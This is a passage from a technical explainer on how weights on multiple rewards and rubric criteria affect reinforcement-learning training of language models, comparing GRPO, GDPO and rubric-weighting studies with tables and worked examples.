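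It is unclear which algorithm trains better models. Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes on seven rewards. GDPO's average pass rate was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO's at three sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest. CorrGRPO's was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO's. Because CorrGRPO keeps the same trade-offs as GRPO within each group, this gain must come from the size of the updates and how much each prompt contributes to them.

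### GDPO's weight experiment

Liu and colleagues directly tested whether lowering a reward's weight reduces that reward's influence on a model's behavior. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned one reward, and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text) earned another. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried four weights on length.

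They then repeated the experiment with a conditioned reward, which gives credit for brevity only if the answer is also correct. The table shows the share of answers that were too long on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, with accuracy in parentheses. Before training, 85.6% of the model's answers were too long, and its accuracy was 55.4%.

| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
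|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% (50.2%) | 0.2% (53.1%) | 29.2% (53.3%) | 12.3% (57.7%) |
| 0.75 | 2.5% (51.2%) | 1.5% (54.4%) | 38.3% (55.5%) | 31.9% (56.0%) |
| 0.5 | 2.3% (52.1%) | 0.8% (53.8%) | 43.8% (56.5%) | 32.1% (57.7%) |
| 0.25 | 4.9% (53.3%) | 3.9% (54.7%) | 51.2% (56.8%) | 32.8% (57.7%) |

With the ordinary length reward, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of over-long answers. The share was slightly lower at 0.5 than at 0.75, although reducing the weight should have raised it. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then over 95% of answers met the limit.

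Liu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since a model can learn to be brief much faster than it can learn mathematics. In a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 of 500 training steps, while correctness at first fell. Once nearly all answers are short enough, the length reward hardly varies, so changing its weight has little effect. The cancellation on problems where every answer is wrong may have contributed under GRPO, but it can't be the main cause, because GDPO avoids it and gave similar results.

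A simple calculation also helps to explain the results. Ignoring normalization, suppose that going over the limit raises the chance of a correct answer from p to q. The longer answer then has the higher expected reward only if

q − p > weight on length

At a weight of 0.5, a longer answer scores higher only if the extra text raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Probably few problems offer such a gain, so the short answer scores higher on almost every problem at weights of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

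With the conditioned reward, the longer answer wins if

q / p > 1 + weight on length

If extra text raises the chance of success from 10% to 30%, then at all four weights the ordinary reward favors the short answer and the conditioned reward favors the long one. If it raises the chance from 50% to 70%, the conditioned reward favors the long answer only at a weight of 0.25. Changing the weight therefore changes the best choice on only some problems, which fits the steady increase under GRPO from 29.2% to 51.2%.

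The conditioned reward raised accuracy but also led to more over-long answers. With equal weights, GDPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and its share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO gained less accuracy and produced many more over-long answers. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each counts for 3.3 percentage points and small differences in accuracy mean little. But averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the conditioned reward also raised GDPO's accuracy by 1.6 points, while GRPO's was unchanged.

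Rewarding brevity only in correct answers makes the objective non-additive, because the length reward is a product of correctness and brevity. A wrong answer earns 0, a correct long one earns 1, and a correct short one earns 1 plus the weight on length. Any positive weight therefore ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, whereas an additive objective does so only if the weight on length is small enough. The condition also stops the model from learning to write short wrong answers, since they earn no reward for brevity.

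Ye and colleagues instead reward their captioning model for fluent language only if the caption's length, relative to a reference caption, falls within a set range. Without this condition, the model could mention more of the image by writing very long captions, or avoid errors by writing very short ones. The weight on fluency therefore also sets the penalty for leaving the range, so a large weight might mean that the developer cares about fluency, length or both.

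### Rubrics and three kinds of weights

Developers also train models against rubrics, usually with a weight on each criterion. Fan and colleagues showed that judges score some criteria more decisively than others. They also compared equal weights, the benchmark's official weights, and weights that a small network learned from labeled examples. The comparison covered ten settings, from two AI judges and five ways of combining scores. They measured the share of answer groups that the total score ranked entirely in the right order.

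Official weights lowered this share in four of the ten settings, raised it in four and left it unchanged in two. Learned weights raised it in nine settings, by up to 5.2 percentage points, and lowered it by 0.2 points in the tenth.

This test does not show that the official weights misjudge importance, because its correct order ranked answers by how many criteria they met, with every criterion counting equally. Weights that make some criteria count more would be expected to move the ranking away from that order. The learned weights could do better because the network learned to compensate for the judge's uneven scoring. A criterion might receive a large learned weight because the judge scores it cautiously, even though it matters no more than the others.

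The learned weights also do not simply cancel the differences in the judge's scoring. When Fan and colleagues rescaled every criterion so that meeting it added the same amount on average, the share of correctly ordered groups fell from 75.3% to 70.3% for one judge. If a criterion's score rises only slightly when the criterion is met, scaling it up also scales up its noise.

### Weights meant to express importance

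Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, try to estimate how important each criterion is. In their example of how equal weights fail, an answer that names the wrong capital of France scores higher than a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

In their method, a language model compares every pair of criteria and picks the one that is more important for a given prompt. It compares each pair in both orders, and the method accepts a preference only if the two replies agree. An accepted preference counts as a fixed ratio, such as 2 to 1, and the method derives the weights from these ratios as in the Analytic Hierarchy Process. If the replies contradict each other too much, the language model is prompted to reconsider them. The model isn't given any answers to the prompt, so the weights can't depend on how much those answers vary.

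On six benchmarks that record which of two answers is better, these weights identified the better answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. Asking a language model directly for numerical weights changed accuracy by less than a percentage point in either direction. These results are compatible with the result for official weights, because the target here was the better answer overall, not a count of criteria.

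The importance weights also helped in training. Yang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO and compared their answers with a reference model's, controlling for length. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 30.1% to 33.8% with equal weights and to 37.7% with importance weights. But another method, which reduces the weight of overlapping criteria and doesn't consider importance, reached 36.5%. Avoiding double counting may therefore account for some of the improvement over equal weights.

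The order of these weights is also more meaningful than their size. The language model supplies only the order, and Yang and colleagues chose the fixed ratio separately for each benchmark. Accuracy was about the same for every ratio they tried from 2 upward. With two criteria, a ratio of 2 gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33, while a ratio of 5 gives 0.83 and 0.17. The benchmarks can't show which pair better describes how much the criteria matter.

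### Weights that follow the model's mistakes

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) changes the weights during training on medical questions. Each criterion belongs to one of four classes of severity, from "nice-to-have" to "contraindication", and starts with the weight for its class. At the end of each stage of training, a judge measures how often the model still fails each group of similar criteria. Groups that the model fails more often than average gain weight, and the others lose it. Limits on these changes keep the weights of more severe criteria above those of less severe criteria of the same type.

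In one illustration, a criterion about using evidence drops from 6 points to 5, and a penalty for overstating findings rises from 6 to 8. The weights change because of what the model still gets wrong at that stage, not because anyone has decided that overstatement matters more than before.

The final weights are therefore a poor summary of what the model learned to do. Fan and Yoon retrained a model from the start using only the final rubric. It scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, a test of medical conversations, compared with 8.8 before training, 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric, and 13.0 for the full method. The order was the same on a test with dental X-rays. Each result comes from a single training run, and the full method also rewrites criteria and checks answers for evidence, so the weights account for only part of these differences.

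Fan and Yoon also found a problem that reweighting can't solve. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting some criterion and deleted everything that criterion required. One judge still gave credit in 82% of cases and a newer one in 70%. A weight multiplies the judge's score, so if the judge gives credit for vague safety advice, a larger weight increases the reward for vague safety advice.

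### The geometric limit of weighted sums

No weighted sum could select the (4, 4) answer in the earlier comparison with a minimum rule. Training can miss a compromise in the same way, even if the judge is accurate and the model maximizes the weighted sum perfectly. Suppose training could produce any of three models.

| Model | Accuracy | Answers within the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% |
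| B | 62% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 95% |

The objective is accuracy plus w times the share of answers within the limit. B beats A only if w is above 0.2, and beats C only if w is below 0.057, so no weight makes B the best, even though neither A nor C is better than B on both measures. On a graph of the two measures, B lies below the straight line from A to C. For any given w, points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Raising the sum shifts this line outward, and the last model it touches is always A or C.

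As w rises past 0.133, the best choice switches from A to C, and the share of answers within the limit jumps from 20% to 95%. A developer who wants about 60% could use C for 53% of prompts and A for the rest. This mixture gives 64.7% accuracy and is better than B on average. But no value of w gives the mixture a higher weighted sum than both A and C, and at exactly 0.133 all three tie. Mixing also doesn't help if each answer has to be a reasonable compromise. The Chebyshev rule can select B.

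Even where every compromise is best for some weight, evenly spaced weights usually don't give evenly spaced outcomes. Suppose accuracy in percentage points is 70 − 10s⁴, where s is the share of answers within the limit, and the developer adds a reward of W × s. The total is highest where

40s³ = W

Weights of 10, 20, 30 and 40 then put 63%, 79%, 91% and 100% of answers within the limit. To get 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the developer would need weights of about 0.6, 5, 17 and 40. The right spacing between weights depends on how quickly accuracy falls as s rises, which developers rarely know before training.

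The conditioned GDPO results were also uneven. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 raised the share of over-long answers by 19.6 percentage points, while the next two cuts, to 0.5 and then 0.25, raised it by 0.2 and 0.7 points.

A developer who wants a particular outcome can instead set a target and let the algorithm find the weight. Hu and colleagues mention Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm and adjusts the weight on safety during training. That weight depends on how hard the limit is to meet, so it falls toward zero if the model meets the limit easily, even though the developer was unwilling to trade safety for helpfulness.
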